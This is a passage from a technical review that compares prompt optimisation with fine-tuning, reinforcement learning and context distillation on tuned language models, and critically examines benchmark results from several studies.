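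The two models differed in SFT as well as preference training, so this is an imperfect test of overlap. Li and colleagues also trained a DPO model directly from the SFT model, using the same reward model as TPO. Using TPO with that DPO model would have given a cleaner comparison, but their benchmark results don't include that combination.

Longer responses again explain much of the apparent gain. The Instruct model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 13.6 points, but its length-controlled win rate rose by only 2.2, which could be due to chance in a test of 805 requests. The 5.2-point gain in mathematics is more convincing because those problems have correct answers.

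Most of the improvement in reward came in the first round, so Li and colleagues ran only two rounds in the benchmark tests. They point out that TPO needs far less computation for one request than DPO training does, and estimate the amounts at 9.3 and 72,840 units. But DPO training is done only once, so after about 7,800 requests TPO has used more computation in total.

TPO also requires a capable answering model. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the reward fell over successive rounds, apparently because the model could not follow its own criticism. BPO improved models of similar size, perhaps because a separate rewriter did the harder job of clarifying the request and the answering model only had to respond to it.

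## Alternating prompt search with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The gains from DRPO and BPO were mostly measured by judge models, which may give higher scores to long or lively answers. Questions with a correct answer avoid this problem. They also let a developer combine prompting and training more closely, by searching for a prompt, training the model on the correct answers, and then searching again.

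### Training a model on its own correct answers

*Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization* (Soylu, Potts and Khattab, 2024) tested this combination with a method called BetterTogether, which works on programs that call a language model one or more times per question. For HotPotQA, whose questions each require facts from two Wikipedia pages, the program calls the model twice to write search queries and once to answer. The other two tasks, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and Iris (naming a flower's species from four measurements), need only one call.

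The full method has three steps:

1. Search for a prompt. The program attempts some training questions and keeps a record of every model call that led to a correct final answer. The search then tries several prompts, each with up to three of these records as in-context examples, and keeps the one that scores best on other questions.
2. Fine-tune. With that prompt in place, the program attempts all the training questions. The correct attempts become SFT data, but with the plain prompt put back in place of the optimised one.
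3. Search again, this time with the fine-tuned model.

The search chooses examples but does not rewrite the instructions. The model also produces all of its own examples and training data, so unlike the models in the DRPO study, it cannot benefit from a stronger model's tuning.

Soylu and colleagues started from three tuned models: Mistral 7B Instruct, Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each sequence of steps, averaged over three runs.

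| Steps | HotPotQA: Mistral | HotPotQA: Llama 2 | HotPotQA: Llama 3 | GSM8K: Mistral | GSM8K: Llama 2 | GSM8K: Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain prompt) | 17.2 | 13.2 | 31.6 | 40.3 | 24.0 | 72.7 |
| Prompt | 33.8 | 33.3 | 46.9 | 46.4 | 26.0 | 77.9 |
| Prompt, prompt | 33.8 | 32.6 | 46.5 | 47.7 | 24.7 | 77.6 |
| Fine-tune | 22.9 | 12.2 | 34.8 | 40.7 | 24.0 | 75.1 |
| Fine-tune, prompt | 33.0 | 34.2 | 43.6 | 48.3 | 26.6 | 78.9 |
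| Prompt, fine-tune | 36.3 | 32.7 | 42.8 | 47.3 | 27.3 | 77.6 |
| Prompt, fine-tune, prompt | 37.6 | 34.8 | 46.7 | 46.8 | 26.3 | 77.0 |

The optimised prompt improved every model as its vendor released it, by 15 to 20 points on HotPotQA and 2 to 6 on GSM8K. It also improved every model after the extra fine-tuning. On HotPotQA, for example, it raised the fine-tuned Mistral model from 22.9 to 33.0 and the fine-tuned Llama 3 model from 34.8 to 43.6. This is stacking as defined earlier, measured by correct answers.

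Some of the gain probably comes from format. A HotPotQA answer is marked correct only if it matches the reference, ignoring capitals, spaces and punctuation, so "The answer is the Key deer" would fail where "Key deer" would pass. A few examples with short answers teach the model to answer in this form. Llama 2 got nothing right on Iris with the plain prompt, although guessing among three species should get about a third right, so it presumably failed on format too. An instruction to answer in as few words as possible would have been a useful control.

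### How much the fine-tuning added

For Mistral and Llama 3, fine-tuning followed by a prompt search had little or no advantage over a prompt search alone. On HotPotQA, the search alone scored 33.8 with Mistral and 46.9 with Llama 3, both higher than with fine-tuning first. On GSM8K, fine-tuning first was better by 1.9 and 1.0 points.

The abstract's two figures give the same impression. Using both methods beat fine-tuning alone by up to 60% on average, but beat prompt optimisation alone by only up to 6%.

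This training was light, however. It used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. The model was also trained only on questions it had already answered correctly. Soylu and colleagues accept that stronger fine-tuning might remove the need for prompt search. More of the same training helped little, and in one case a second round cut Llama 3's score on GSM8K from 75.1 to 44.1.

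The best strategy combined prompt search with fine-tuning in seven of the nine combinations of model and task. But which of the three such strategies worked best varied from case to case, so a developer would not know in advance which to choose. The full three-step sequence beat a single prompt search in only five of the nine cases.

Three of the nine cases also come from Iris, which has a test set of 50 flowers. The same prompt search on Llama 3 scored 62%, 96% and 80% in three runs. The clearest benefit was for Mistral on HotPotQA, where the three-step sequence beat the best prompt-only result by 3.8 points on 1,500 questions.

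These results also cover all four conditions of the design described earlier, with the vendor's model in place of the untuned one. On HotPotQA, the interaction was −6.5 points for both Mistral and Llama 3, and +1.9 for Llama 2. On GSM8K, it ranged from −1.4 to +1.5. The prompt added less after fine-tuning in the three cases where fine-tuning had raised the score by more than two points, and slightly more in the other three. We would expect this pattern if training and prompting fix some of the same mistakes. But chance errors in the fine-tuned score would produce a similar pattern, so six cases are only weak evidence of such an overlap.

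### GRPO: learning from a group of attempts

Reinforcement learning also uses the failed attempts that BetterTogether discards. Much recent work relies on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which is simpler to run than PPO because it does not need a second network to estimate an answer's expected reward.

For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and a program gives each one a reward r. GRPO then compares each answer with its own group:

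advantage = (r − group's mean reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model answers a question four times and only the first answer is right, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the first answer more likely and those of the others less likely. The full objective averages this over all answers and tokens:

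maximise min( ω · A, clip(ω, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here A is the advantage, and ω is the probability of a token under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. The clip function keeps ω within ε of 1, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability too much in one update. The last term is the same kind of penalty that PPO uses in RLHF.

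If every answer in a group is wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. A better prompt can make this less common by raising the chance that each answer is right. With groups of 12 answers and a 2% chance that each is right, 78% of groups contain no correct answer. If a better prompt raises that chance to 20%, the share falls to 7%.

### GEPA: rewriting the prompt instead of the weights

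A reward of 0 tells GRPO that an attempt failed, but not why. The attempt itself often contains the reason, such as an error message or a search that missed a document. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, use this text to improve the prompt. Their method keeps a pool of candidate prompts and repeats these steps:

1. Choose a prompt to improve. For each validation question, the program notes which candidates have the best score. It drops candidates that another one outclasses across the questions, then picks one of the rest at random, favouring those that lead on many questions.
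2. Run the task with that prompt on a few training questions, and record the model's reasoning, the scores and any written feedback.
3. Have a language model read these records and rewrite the prompt for one step of the task.
4. Try the new prompt on the same few questions. If the score improves, the prompt joins the pool and the program tests it on all the validation questions.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

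GEPA's selection rule keeps prompts that do extremely well on a few questions, even if their average score is mediocre. The rule made a large difference on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, where GEPA averaged 61.3, compared with 54.9 when the search always built on the prompt with the highest average. In the DRPO study, by contrast, a greedy search did almost as well as a wider one.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO and with MIPROv2, an older optimiser that searches for instructions and in-context examples together. All three methods started from the same tuned version of Qwen3 8B.

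| Task | Plain prompt | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for a claim) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (protecting private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
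| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 |

GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six tasks, using an average of about 3,900 attempts per task compared with GRPO's 24,000. GEPA also scored 9.6 points higher than the plain prompt, which is good evidence that a prompt can improve a tuned model's accuracy.

However, the plain prompts were very short. For one step of HotPotQA, the whole prompt was an instruction to produce a query from the question and a summary. GEPA's version included instructions to target documents that the first search had missed, with examples such as searching for the population of a whole region when the summary covered only one parish. A person who knew the task could have written some of this by hand, and it is unclear how much of the gain would have remained over a hand-written prompt.

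GRPO may also have been a weak baseline, since 24,000 attempts raised the model's HotPotQA score by only one point. Agrawal and colleagues used LoRA for the main comparison, but report a similar result when GRPO trained all the weights. GRPO did better than GEPA on AIME, although that test has only 30 problems.

Prompt search can also make a tuned model worse. MIPROv2 lowered the AIME score by more than seven points. A variant of GEPA that merges successful prompts scored 28.2 on IFBench, below the plain prompt's 36.9.

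The comparison of GEPA with GRPO doesn't test GEPA's prompts on the GRPO-trained models, so it can't show whether the gains from the two methods add together.

### mmGRPO: a prompt search before reinforcement learning

In *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs*, Ziems, Soylu and colleagues (2025) first used MIPROv2 to find prompts, then kept those prompts fixed and trained the weights with reinforcement learning.

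Their algorithm, mmGRPO, adapts GRPO to programs with several model calls. Two attempts at the same question may involve different numbers of calls, so it isn't obvious which outputs to compare. mmGRPO groups calls that play the same role, such as the second search query in each of 12 attempts, and gives each call the reward of its attempt's final result. A good query can therefore receive a low reward because the final answer was bad, but across many attempts, better queries should tend to earn higher rewards.

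The study used three tasks. In Banking77, the model sorts customers' messages into 77 categories. In PAPILLON, it removes private details from a request, sends the request to a stronger model, and uses the reply to write an answer. In HoVer, it searches for evidence in four rounds. The plain prompts all asked the model to reason before answering, which makes them a somewhat stronger baseline. The scores are averages of three runs.

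| Task and model | Plain prompt | Prompt search only | RL only | Prompt search, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.4 | 59.4 | 63.7 | 63.7 |
| Banking77, Qwen3 8B | 64.6 | 65.9 | 64.9 | 69.1 |
| PAPILLON, Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 86.5 |
| PAPILLON, Qwen3 8B | 78.3 | 78.1 | 83.3 | 81.1 |
| HoVer, Llama 3.1 8B | 59.5 | 63.4 | 60.2 | 68.3 |
| HoVer, Qwen3 8B | 60.6 | 69.3 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
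| Average | 66.3 | 70.0 | 71.2 | 73.4 |

The abstract reports that the combination improves accuracy by 11% over the plain model, a relative figure equal to about seven points. The combination scored an average of 2.2 points higher than reinforcement learning alone, and was better in four cases, equal in one and worse in one. Prompt search gained 3.7 points without reinforcement learning, so the benefits of the two seem to overlap a little. But PAPILLON scores varied by four or five points between runs, which makes the average difference of 1.5 points between these two gains hard to trust.

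On HoVer with Llama 3.1, combining the two methods helped more than the sum of their separate gains. Reinforcement learning alone added 0.7 points and prompt search alone added 3.9, but together they added 8.8. Ziems and colleagues think that the untrained model rarely succeeded on this complicated task, so it had few good attempts to learn from until the prompt improved. This is plausible because GRPO scores each attempt relative to the others in its group, so a group whose attempts all score the same provides no learning signal.

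Ziems and colleagues' examples from HoVer also suggest why the gains from prompt optimisation and reinforcement learning might overlap. For a claim about two actors in a web series, the model with the plain prompt wrote its search query as a full question and found none of the three relevant documents. With the optimised prompt, it searched for "Alex Wise Iron Fist character" and found two. After reinforcement learning, it wrote a longer list of keywords and found all three. Both methods led it to search with keywords, which suited the search engine. The researchers picked these examples by hand from cases where reinforcement learning had done better, so they don't show how common this pattern is.

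The average gain of 2.2 points comes from comparing two models with different weights, one trained with the plain prompt and the other with the optimised prompt, so it does not isolate what prompt optimisation adds to an already trained model. A strict test would freeze the model trained with the plain prompt and then search for a better prompt. Soylu and colleagues did this after SFT, but Ziems and colleagues did not run the steps in that order.

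### Updating the prompt and the weights together

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, update the prompt throughout training. Their method, E-SPL, keeps a population of system prompts and does the following in each round:

1. Choose several system prompts from the population, and have the model attempt the same problems several times with each.
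2. Update the weights with reinforcement learning. The baseline for each attempt is the average reward for that problem with that prompt, so the model gets no credit merely for having received a good prompt.
3. Rank the prompts by their average reward in this round.
4. Have a language model study the attempts made with the top prompt, write down lessons, and edit the prompt accordingly. The new version joins the population. Sometimes it also combines the strengths of several prompts in a new one.

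The weights change after every round, so a prompt's score from an earlier round is out of date. E-SPL therefore treats each round as a tournament. It tests the prompts on the same problems with the same weights and uses only their order. TrueSkill, a rating system designed for ranking players, combines the results from different rounds and tracks the uncertainty of each rating. A new prompt inherits its parent's rating with extra uncertainty, and the selection rule favours prompts with uncertain ratings, so new prompts get tested.

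The resulting prompts for mathematics contain general advice, such as rechecking important quantities by another method, and specialised tips, such as which technique to try on sums over pairs of numbers with no common factor. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the prompt stores knowledge that can be put into words, while training the weights helps the model apply it reliably.

| Test | Model | RL only | E-SPL |
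|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | DeepSeek-v3.1 | 56.3% | 60.6% |
| HMMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | DeepSeek-v3.1 | 50.0% | 52.7% |
| BeyondAIME, after training on easier AIME problems | DeepSeek-v3.1 | 38.8% | 45.1% |
| Answering questions with a search engine | gpt-oss-120b | 44.2% | 48.6% |

E-SPL was better on all four tests and gained most on problems harder than its training problems. Zhang and colleagues also ran the prompt evolution with frozen weights, and report that E-SPL did better in every setting. They conclude that prompt and weight updates are "deeply synergistic".

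These scores don't support a claim that strong. A combination can beat each of its parts even if the parts overlap heavily, and synergy would require a combined gain larger than the sum of the separate gains. The tests are also small. A gain of 4.3 points on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 is little more than one extra problem per attempt, and 4.4 points on the 64-question search test is about three questions.

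The models are much larger than those in the other studies, at 671 billion parameters for DeepSeek-v3.1 and 120 billion for gpt-oss-120b. This gives some reason to think the benefit isn't limited to small models. As with mmGRPO, however, the comparison changes both weights and prompt, so it doesn't show what the evolved prompt would add to the RL-only model.

### A better prompt that made no difference after training

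In *Grounded in Reality*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) found almost no lasting benefit from an optimised prompt. They trained two sizes of Qwen 2.5 Instruct to ask customers about their symptoms, one question at a time, and to stop once the model had enough information to suggest a medicine. The training data came from real conversations with pharmacists. The models received a high reward for questions about information that the pharmacist went on to collect.

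Here the prompt search came before reinforcement learning and aimed to improve the answers the model would train on. Thirty rounds of search raised the average reward on 100 calibration samples from 2.69 to 3.07. Wei and colleagues then used GRPO to train models with the original prompt and with the optimised one. The table gives the average reward in the final test.

| Model | Before training | Trained with original prompt | Trained with optimised prompt |
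|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 2.174 | 3.272 | 3.214 |
| 32 billion parameters | 2.431 | 3.145 | 3.166 |

Before training, the better prompt improved performance by about 0.38. After training, the smaller model did 0.058 worse with it and the larger model did 0.021 better, and both differences are small enough to be due to chance. Training seems to have taught the models what the prompt had provided.

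This is plausible because the two prompts differ little. The optimised one described the model as a "health consultant" instead of a "medical assistant", and asked for three or four answer choices instead of two or three. Otherwise it mostly reworded the same rules. It contained no facts or strategies that the model couldn't learn from thousands of rewarded attempts, whereas E-SPL's prompts contain many.

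Wei and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the task was narrow enough for a simple handwritten prompt to work well. They consider automatic prompt calibration essential in their commercial service, which covers more conditions and business rules, but they base this on experience rather than a measured comparison. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of the original prompt. One part describes it as handwritten, while another reports that the same kind of automatic search had already calibrated it before the main training runs. If the second account is right, the study compared two optimised prompts.

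### Partial overlap in chemistry

Malikussaid and Nuha (2025), in *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM for Chemical Synthesis*, report results for all four cells. They fine-tuned Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model, on about 31,000 examples of molecules and reactions, then tested it with a basic prompt and an optimised one. The table shows how often its answers had the right format, described a molecule that could exist, and proposed a workable way to make it.

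| | Right format | Valid molecule | Workable synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, basic prompt | 12.3% | 15.7% | 8.4% |
| Original model, optimised prompt | 54.0% | 50.6% | 26.6% |
| Fine-tuned model, basic prompt | 68.5% | 72.1% | 51.2% |
| Fine-tuned model, optimised prompt | 96.3% | 97.4% | 74.4% |

The optimised prompt added 23 to 28 points to the fine-tuned model's scores, a large gain on top of fine-tuning. Malikussaid and Nuha still describe the result as "diminishing returns rather than true synergy", because fine-tuning raised validity less with the optimised prompt (47 points) than with the basic one (56 points).

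This conclusion depends on the scale, as the earlier example with log-odds suggested it might:

| Interaction | Right format | Valid molecule | Workable synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| In percentage points | −13.9 | −9.6 | +5.0 |
| In log-odds | +0.36 | +0.97 | −0.36 |

All three signs reverse when the effects are measured in log-odds instead of percentage points. In percentage points, the prompt and the fine-tuning overlap on format and validity, but those scores were approaching 100% and had little room to rise. In log-odds, the prompt had a stronger effect on the fine-tuned model for both measures, and the only overlap was on synthesis. The data therefore don't settle whether prompting and training made the same improvements. The raw scores do support keeping the prompt, because the fine-tuned model produced an invalid molecule 28% of the time without it and less than 3% of the time with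 it.

Different parts of the prompt helped with different things. When Malikussaid and Nuha removed the format instructions, the fine-tuned model's format score fell by 16.5 points, but validity hardly changed. When they removed the chemical constraints, validity fell by 9.1 points and workable syntheses by 9.9. Stating the rules in the prompt still helped after fine-tuning on 31,000 examples.

The prompt appears to have been carefully developed by people, not found by automatic search. *VALID-Mol* (2025), an earlier study from the same project, describes improving a prompt in stages and measuring the gain from each version. The results therefore show that a better prompt can still help after domain training, but they do not show that an automatic search would have found it.

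### Which step should come first

Searching for a prompt before training can produce better training data. In BetterTogether, Llama 2 answered so few Iris questions correctly with the plain prompt that there was nothing to fine-tune on, but a prompt search yielded enough correct answers to use. The same reasoning applies to GRPO, where a group of answers provides no training signal if they all get the same reward. A better prompt gives some of these groups a mix of rewards.

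Searching last has a different advantage, because the prompt can then suit the model that will use it. On HotPotQA and GSM8K, fine-tuning first and searching afterwards was better in four of six comparisons, by 0.8 to 1.5 points. Searching first was better in the other two, by 3.3 points on HotPotQA with Mistral and 0.7 on GSM8K with Llama 2. These results don't support a general rule, except that a model that almost never succeeds with its current prompt probably needs a better prompt before training.

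### Whether to search again after each weight update

BetterTogether tests whether prompt search still helps after fine-tuning by running a prompt search, fine-tuning the model and then searching again. The second search raised HotPotQA scores by 1.3 to 3.9 points and lowered GSM8K scores by 0.5 to 1.0. On Iris, it reversed most or all of the drop that followed fine-tuning. Mistral scored 57.3% after the first search, 30.7% after fine-tuning and 52.7% after the second search, while Llama 3 went from 79.3% to 44.0% and back to 79.3%.

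Fine-tuning can therefore undo a prompt's benefit, even when the training data came from answers the prompt helped produce. Soylu and colleagues don't explain the drop, but it may be related to their use of the plain prompt in the training data, which other researchers do deliberately to train a prompt's effect into the weights. mmGRPO avoids a mismatch between training and later use by using the same optimised prompt for both.

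Good instructions can also remain useful after a much bigger change than a round of fine-tuning. When Agrawal and colleagues used the prompts that GEPA had found for Qwen3 8B with GPT-4.1 Mini, a model from another company, the average score rose by 9.0 points. Prompts that GEPA had optimised for GPT-4.1 Mini itself raised it by 12.2 points, so the transferred prompts gave about three-quarters of the benefit. These prompts mostly explained how to do the task, which stays the same when the model changes. A prompt that corrects one model's tendencies would probably not transfer as well.

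After updating a model's weights, a developer can first score the old prompt and a plain one on the new model. If the old prompt no longer clearly beats the plain one, another search is worth trying, and it takes little compute compared with the training. In Ziems and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning took an average of 18.7 hours on two GPUs, while a prompt search took 1.4 hours on one. A new search after every training run would have added less than 4% to the GPU time.

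## Training the prompt's effect into the weights

Soylu and colleagues used a better prompt to generate answers, then replaced it with the plain prompt in the training data, so their models had to learn to give those answers without the better prompt. This is called context distillation. If it works, the trained model behaves as though the better prompt were always there, so adding that prompt afterwards might help little. Whether a prompt still improves a tuned model could then depend on which prompts its developers used to make the training data.

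### Removing the prompt but keeping its answers

Context distillation has three steps:

1. Place the prompt before a set of requests and let the model answer them.
2. Delete the prompt, which leaves bare requests paired with the prompted answers.
3. Train a copy of the model to give the same answers to the bare requests.

The loss measures the gap between the old model with the prompt p and the new model without it:

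loss = Σₜ KL( π_old(· | p, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ π_new(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

Here y is an answer that the old model wrote when given the prompt, and KL compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token. Training averages the loss over many requests and answers.

Suppose the prompt is an instruction to use a sad tone, and a user asks how things are going. With the prompt, the old model starts its answer with "Awful" 70% of the time and "Fine" 30% of the time. Without it, the figures are 10% and 90%. The loss for the first word starts at 0.7 · log(0.7 / 0.1) + 0.3 · log(0.3 / 0.9), or about 1.03, and reaches zero when the new model also starts with "Awful" 70% of the time without the prompt.

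Ordinary SFT on the same answers is a cruder version of this, because it uses only the token that the prompted model happened to write. In *Prompt Baking*, Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) trained a model on the probabilities of only the most likely tokens at each position. The model handled new requests properly only if the training included enough of those tokens.

Replacing training with a prompt is harder than training a prompt's effect into the weights. *On the Transformations across Reward Model, Parameter Update, and In-Context Prompt* (2024) formulates the problem of finding a prompt that makes an untrained model behave like a trained one, and describes it as much more difficult to solve.

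### A technique that developers already use

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell and colleagues at Anthropic distilled a prompt for a "helpful, honest, harmless" assistant into a model's weights. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) groups this with methods that distil one fixed context for all requests, while some later methods use a different context for each request.

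In 2023, Meta used "safety context distillation" to train the effect of a safety prompt into Llama 2's weights after the model had already been through RLHF. Its developers evidently thought a prompt could still improve the model at that point. Llama 2 70B Chat, one of the tuned models in the DRPO study, therefore already had the effect of a prompt trained in. DRPO still raised the model's helpfulness scores, but the DRPO prompt mostly contained instructions about things other than safety.

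Later projects distil longer and more varied prompts. *Open Character Training* (2025) trains hand-written descriptions of 11 personas into the instruct versions of three open models, using DPO and then SFT. *Generative Prompt Internalization* (2024) distils long prompts that tell a model how to act as an agent. It also trains the model to write out the prompt's contents and explain how they change its answers, and reports that performance stays high without the prompt.

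### Three things that could happen when the prompt returns

The distillation loss is computed only on the new model without the prompt. It doesn't constrain what the model does when the prompt is added back, so a low loss doesn't show whether the prompt has become redundant.

Take the earlier example of a model that shows some desired behaviour in 20% of its answers, and a prompt that adds 1 to the log-odds. These are the main possibilities:

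| | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20% | 40.5% |
| Distilled, and the prompt is now redundant | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| Distilled halfway, and the prompt supplies the rest | 29.2% | 40.5% |
| Distilled, and the prompt pushes just as hard again | 40.5% | 64.9% |

The second and fourth rows have the same loss because their models behave identically without the prompt, but only the fourth shows stacking. Researchers have to prompt a real model again after distillation to find out which row describes it.

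### Prompting the model again

Bhargava and colleagues ran this test on a version of Llama 3, apparently the tuned one, since their prompts are in chat format. They trained it with LoRA, often for as little as five minutes. Most of the prompts were worked examples for six benchmarks in mathematics, coding, science and common sense.

On all six benchmarks, the distilled models without any prompt scored within 1.4 points of the original model with its examples, so the training had reproduced nearly all of the prompt's effect. When Bhargava and colleagues put the examples back, the distilled models beat the original prompted model on three of the benchmarks. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the score was 1.4 points above the 79.6% that Meta had published for the original model with the same examples. On ASDiv, another set of mathematics problems, the gain was 0.7 points.

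These gains are small. GSM8K has about 1,300 test questions, so the margin of error for a single score near 80% is about two points. The comparison also doesn't measure stacking, because it leaves out the distilled model's score without the prompt. If Meta's figure is a fair substitute for the original prompted model's score, the stacking gain on GSM8K is between zero and 2.8 points. Prompting with worked examples seems to have become mostly redundant in mathematics.

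Simple instructions, such as one to reply only with the user's text in reverse order, gave a different result. On these tasks, the distilled models came within 8% of the prompted original, and prompting them again often produced a sizeable gain over the prompted original.

Bhargava and colleagues then repeated the process, using the prompted model with its current weights as the target, so that the target moves as the weights change. They call this prompt pursuit, and on instruction following they report accuracy 15% to 40% above the original prompted model. If the prompt had stopped having any effect after the first round of distillation, the target would have stopped moving and further rounds would have gained nothing. This is the best evidence that a prompt's effect can accumulate over repeated rounds, although they describe the results as preliminary.

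The difference between the two kinds of prompt may arise because worked examples mainly show a model how to set out a solution, so they help little once it does that by default. Instructions can still help because a model can always follow them more consistently. The study didn't test this explanation.

The weights absorbed facts less completely. Bhargava and colleagues distilled two news items about the arrest and release of Telegram's founder into the model's weights, then tested it on 20 questions. It answered 5% correctly before training. After distillation on the first item, it answered 55% correctly, compared with 65% when the item was in the prompt. With both items, the figures were 77.5% and 80%. A prompt could presumably recover the remainder. It is also the safer place for a fact, because stopping the training early sometimes made the model invent related details.

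Distillation had one advantage over a system prompt, whose influence tends to fade over a long conversation. The personas that Bhargava and colleagues trained into the weights stayed almost constant.

### Distilling optimised system prompts

Unlike that study, *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) distilled system prompts found by automatic search. It used two prompts from an optimiser called MetaSPO, one for answering medical multiple-choice questions and one for deciding whether a statement breaks safety standards.

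Their method reverses the roles in the usual procedure. The new model writes the answers, without the prompt, and the old model reads them with the prompt in place and gives its own probabilities for each token:

loss = (1 / T) · Σₜ KL( π_new(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ π_old(· | p, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

T is the length of the answer. Training corrects mistakes in the new model's own answers instead of using only answers that the old model wrote. This order of the two models in the KL term, called reverse KL, also pushes the new model towards the old one's most likely answers and lets it leave out rarer ones.

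| Task and tuned model | No prompt | Optimised prompt | Distilled, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 76.7 |
| Medical, Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 76.3 |
| Medical, Qwen 2.5 7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 62.3 |
| Safety, Llama 3.1 8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 79.6 |
| Safety, Llama 3.2 3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.1 |
| Safety, Qwen 2.5 7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 78.1 |

The first two columns of scores are further evidence of stacking, since the optimised prompt improved all three tuned models on both tasks. The smallest model's gain of 38.8 points probably comes mostly from better answer formatting, because its starting score of 30.7% is worse than guessing between two answers.

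More surprisingly, the distilled models beat the prompted ones they were copying, by 4.3 to 13.6 points. The same thing happened in Ye and colleagues' experiments on mathematics and games, where they suggest that the new model learned more from the extra training questions. Those experiments were flawed, however, because they saved up to 25 versions of the model, one every two steps, and reported the one with the highest test accuracy. If they also did this in the system prompt experiments, part of the lead comes from using the test questions to choose which version to report.

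Their main results show that the weights can absorb an optimised prompt's benefit and more. The results don't include the distilled models with the system prompt put back, so we don't know whether the prompt would still have added anything.

In another test relevant to prompt pursuit, they let the old model's weights change along with the new one's, so the target kept moving. Medical accuracy for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was 50.0%, compared with 56.8% with a fixed target. On Sokoban, a puzzle game, it was 18.8%, compared with 53.9%. Pushing a model repeatedly in a prompt's direction may help it obey a simple instruction, but it doesn't reliably make its answers more accurate.

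### When distillation exaggerates the prompt

Training can also copy a prompt's unwanted effects into the new model. *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation* (2026) distils a constitution, a written set of principles that the old model sees and the new one doesn't. In pilot studies, the constitution made the old model's answers short and overly cautious, and training with reverse KL made this worse in the new model. The remedy was to fine-tune the old model first so that it gave better answers with the constitution.

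A model trained this way without the remedy would already overshoot the prompt's intended effect. Giving it the same constitution again might well make it worse, though a prompt for fuller answers could help.

### Training data from rewritten requests

A developer can also use better prompts to produce ordinary SFT data. Cheng and colleagues used BPO, their request rewriter, to rewrite the 52,000 requests in Alpaca, a public training set, and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 answer the new versions. They then trained the original Llama 7B and 13B on these responses and compared them with the same models trained on Alpaca's original responses. The table shows the win-rate differences.

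| New responses used | 7B, GPT-4 as judge | 7B, Claude | 13B, GPT-4 | 13B, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +22.4 | +19.0 | +36.5 | +32.1 |
| 52,000 | +26.7 | +22.2 | +53.8 | +41.1 |

A model trained on 1,000 of the new responses therefore beat one trained on 52 times as many original ones. The smallest test set again inflates the averages. If every request counts equally, GPT-4's figures for 1,000 responses fall from 22.4 to 15.8 and from 36.5 to 30.9. Both lower figures are still well outside the range of chance.

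The study didn't train a model on 1,000 of the original responses, so we can't tell how much of the gain in the first row comes from rewriting. LIMA showed that a small set of good examples can be enough for SFT. The second row is a fairer test because both sides have the same number of responses, and the advantage of the rewritten requests is even larger there.

Cheng and colleagues' description doesn't make clear whether the training data paired the new responses with the original requests or the rewritten ones. Using the original requests would be context distillation, and the models would have learned to answer vague questions more fully. If the data used the rewritten requests, the models would have learned from better answers to clearer questions, and might still need a rewriter to do their best. Running BPO on the trained models would have helped to settle this, but the experiment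 didn't include that step.

Singla and colleagues write that DRPO could produce training data in the same way, but leave that to future work. They value how quickly a prompt can be adapted to new preferences, which a developer gives up by training the prompt's effect into the weights.

### What this implies for current models

If a developer generates training answers with a good system prompt and then trains the model on them without the prompt, customers who later write a similar prompt will probably gain less from it. This could be one reason for smaller gains on newer models. Researchers do make prompts for this purpose. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), a language model writes safety system prompts in several styles for use in distillation.

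The experiments show that training can absorb most of a prompt's effect. In Bhargava and colleagues' mathematics tests, the same prompt added very little after training. Whether this has happened to commercial models on a large scale can only be inferred, because outsiders usually can't see which prompts a vendor used to make its training data. The results for simple instructions also suggest that a prompt can still help after its effect has been trained into a model.

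A model trained to absorb one prompt can still benefit from others. Bhargava and colleagues gave each distilled model the worked examples for the other benchmarks, and accuracy fell by 3.4% at most. A prompt can also supply information that won't be in the weights however the vendor made its training data, such as a shop's returns policy. A new prompt search would start from the distilled model's remaining mistakes, so it might find a prompt that the training hadn't covered.

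Ye and colleagues could test this by adding two conditions to their experiment: the distilled model with its old system prompt, and the distilled model with a system prompt found by a new search.

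## Safety and honesty instructions on models already trained for them

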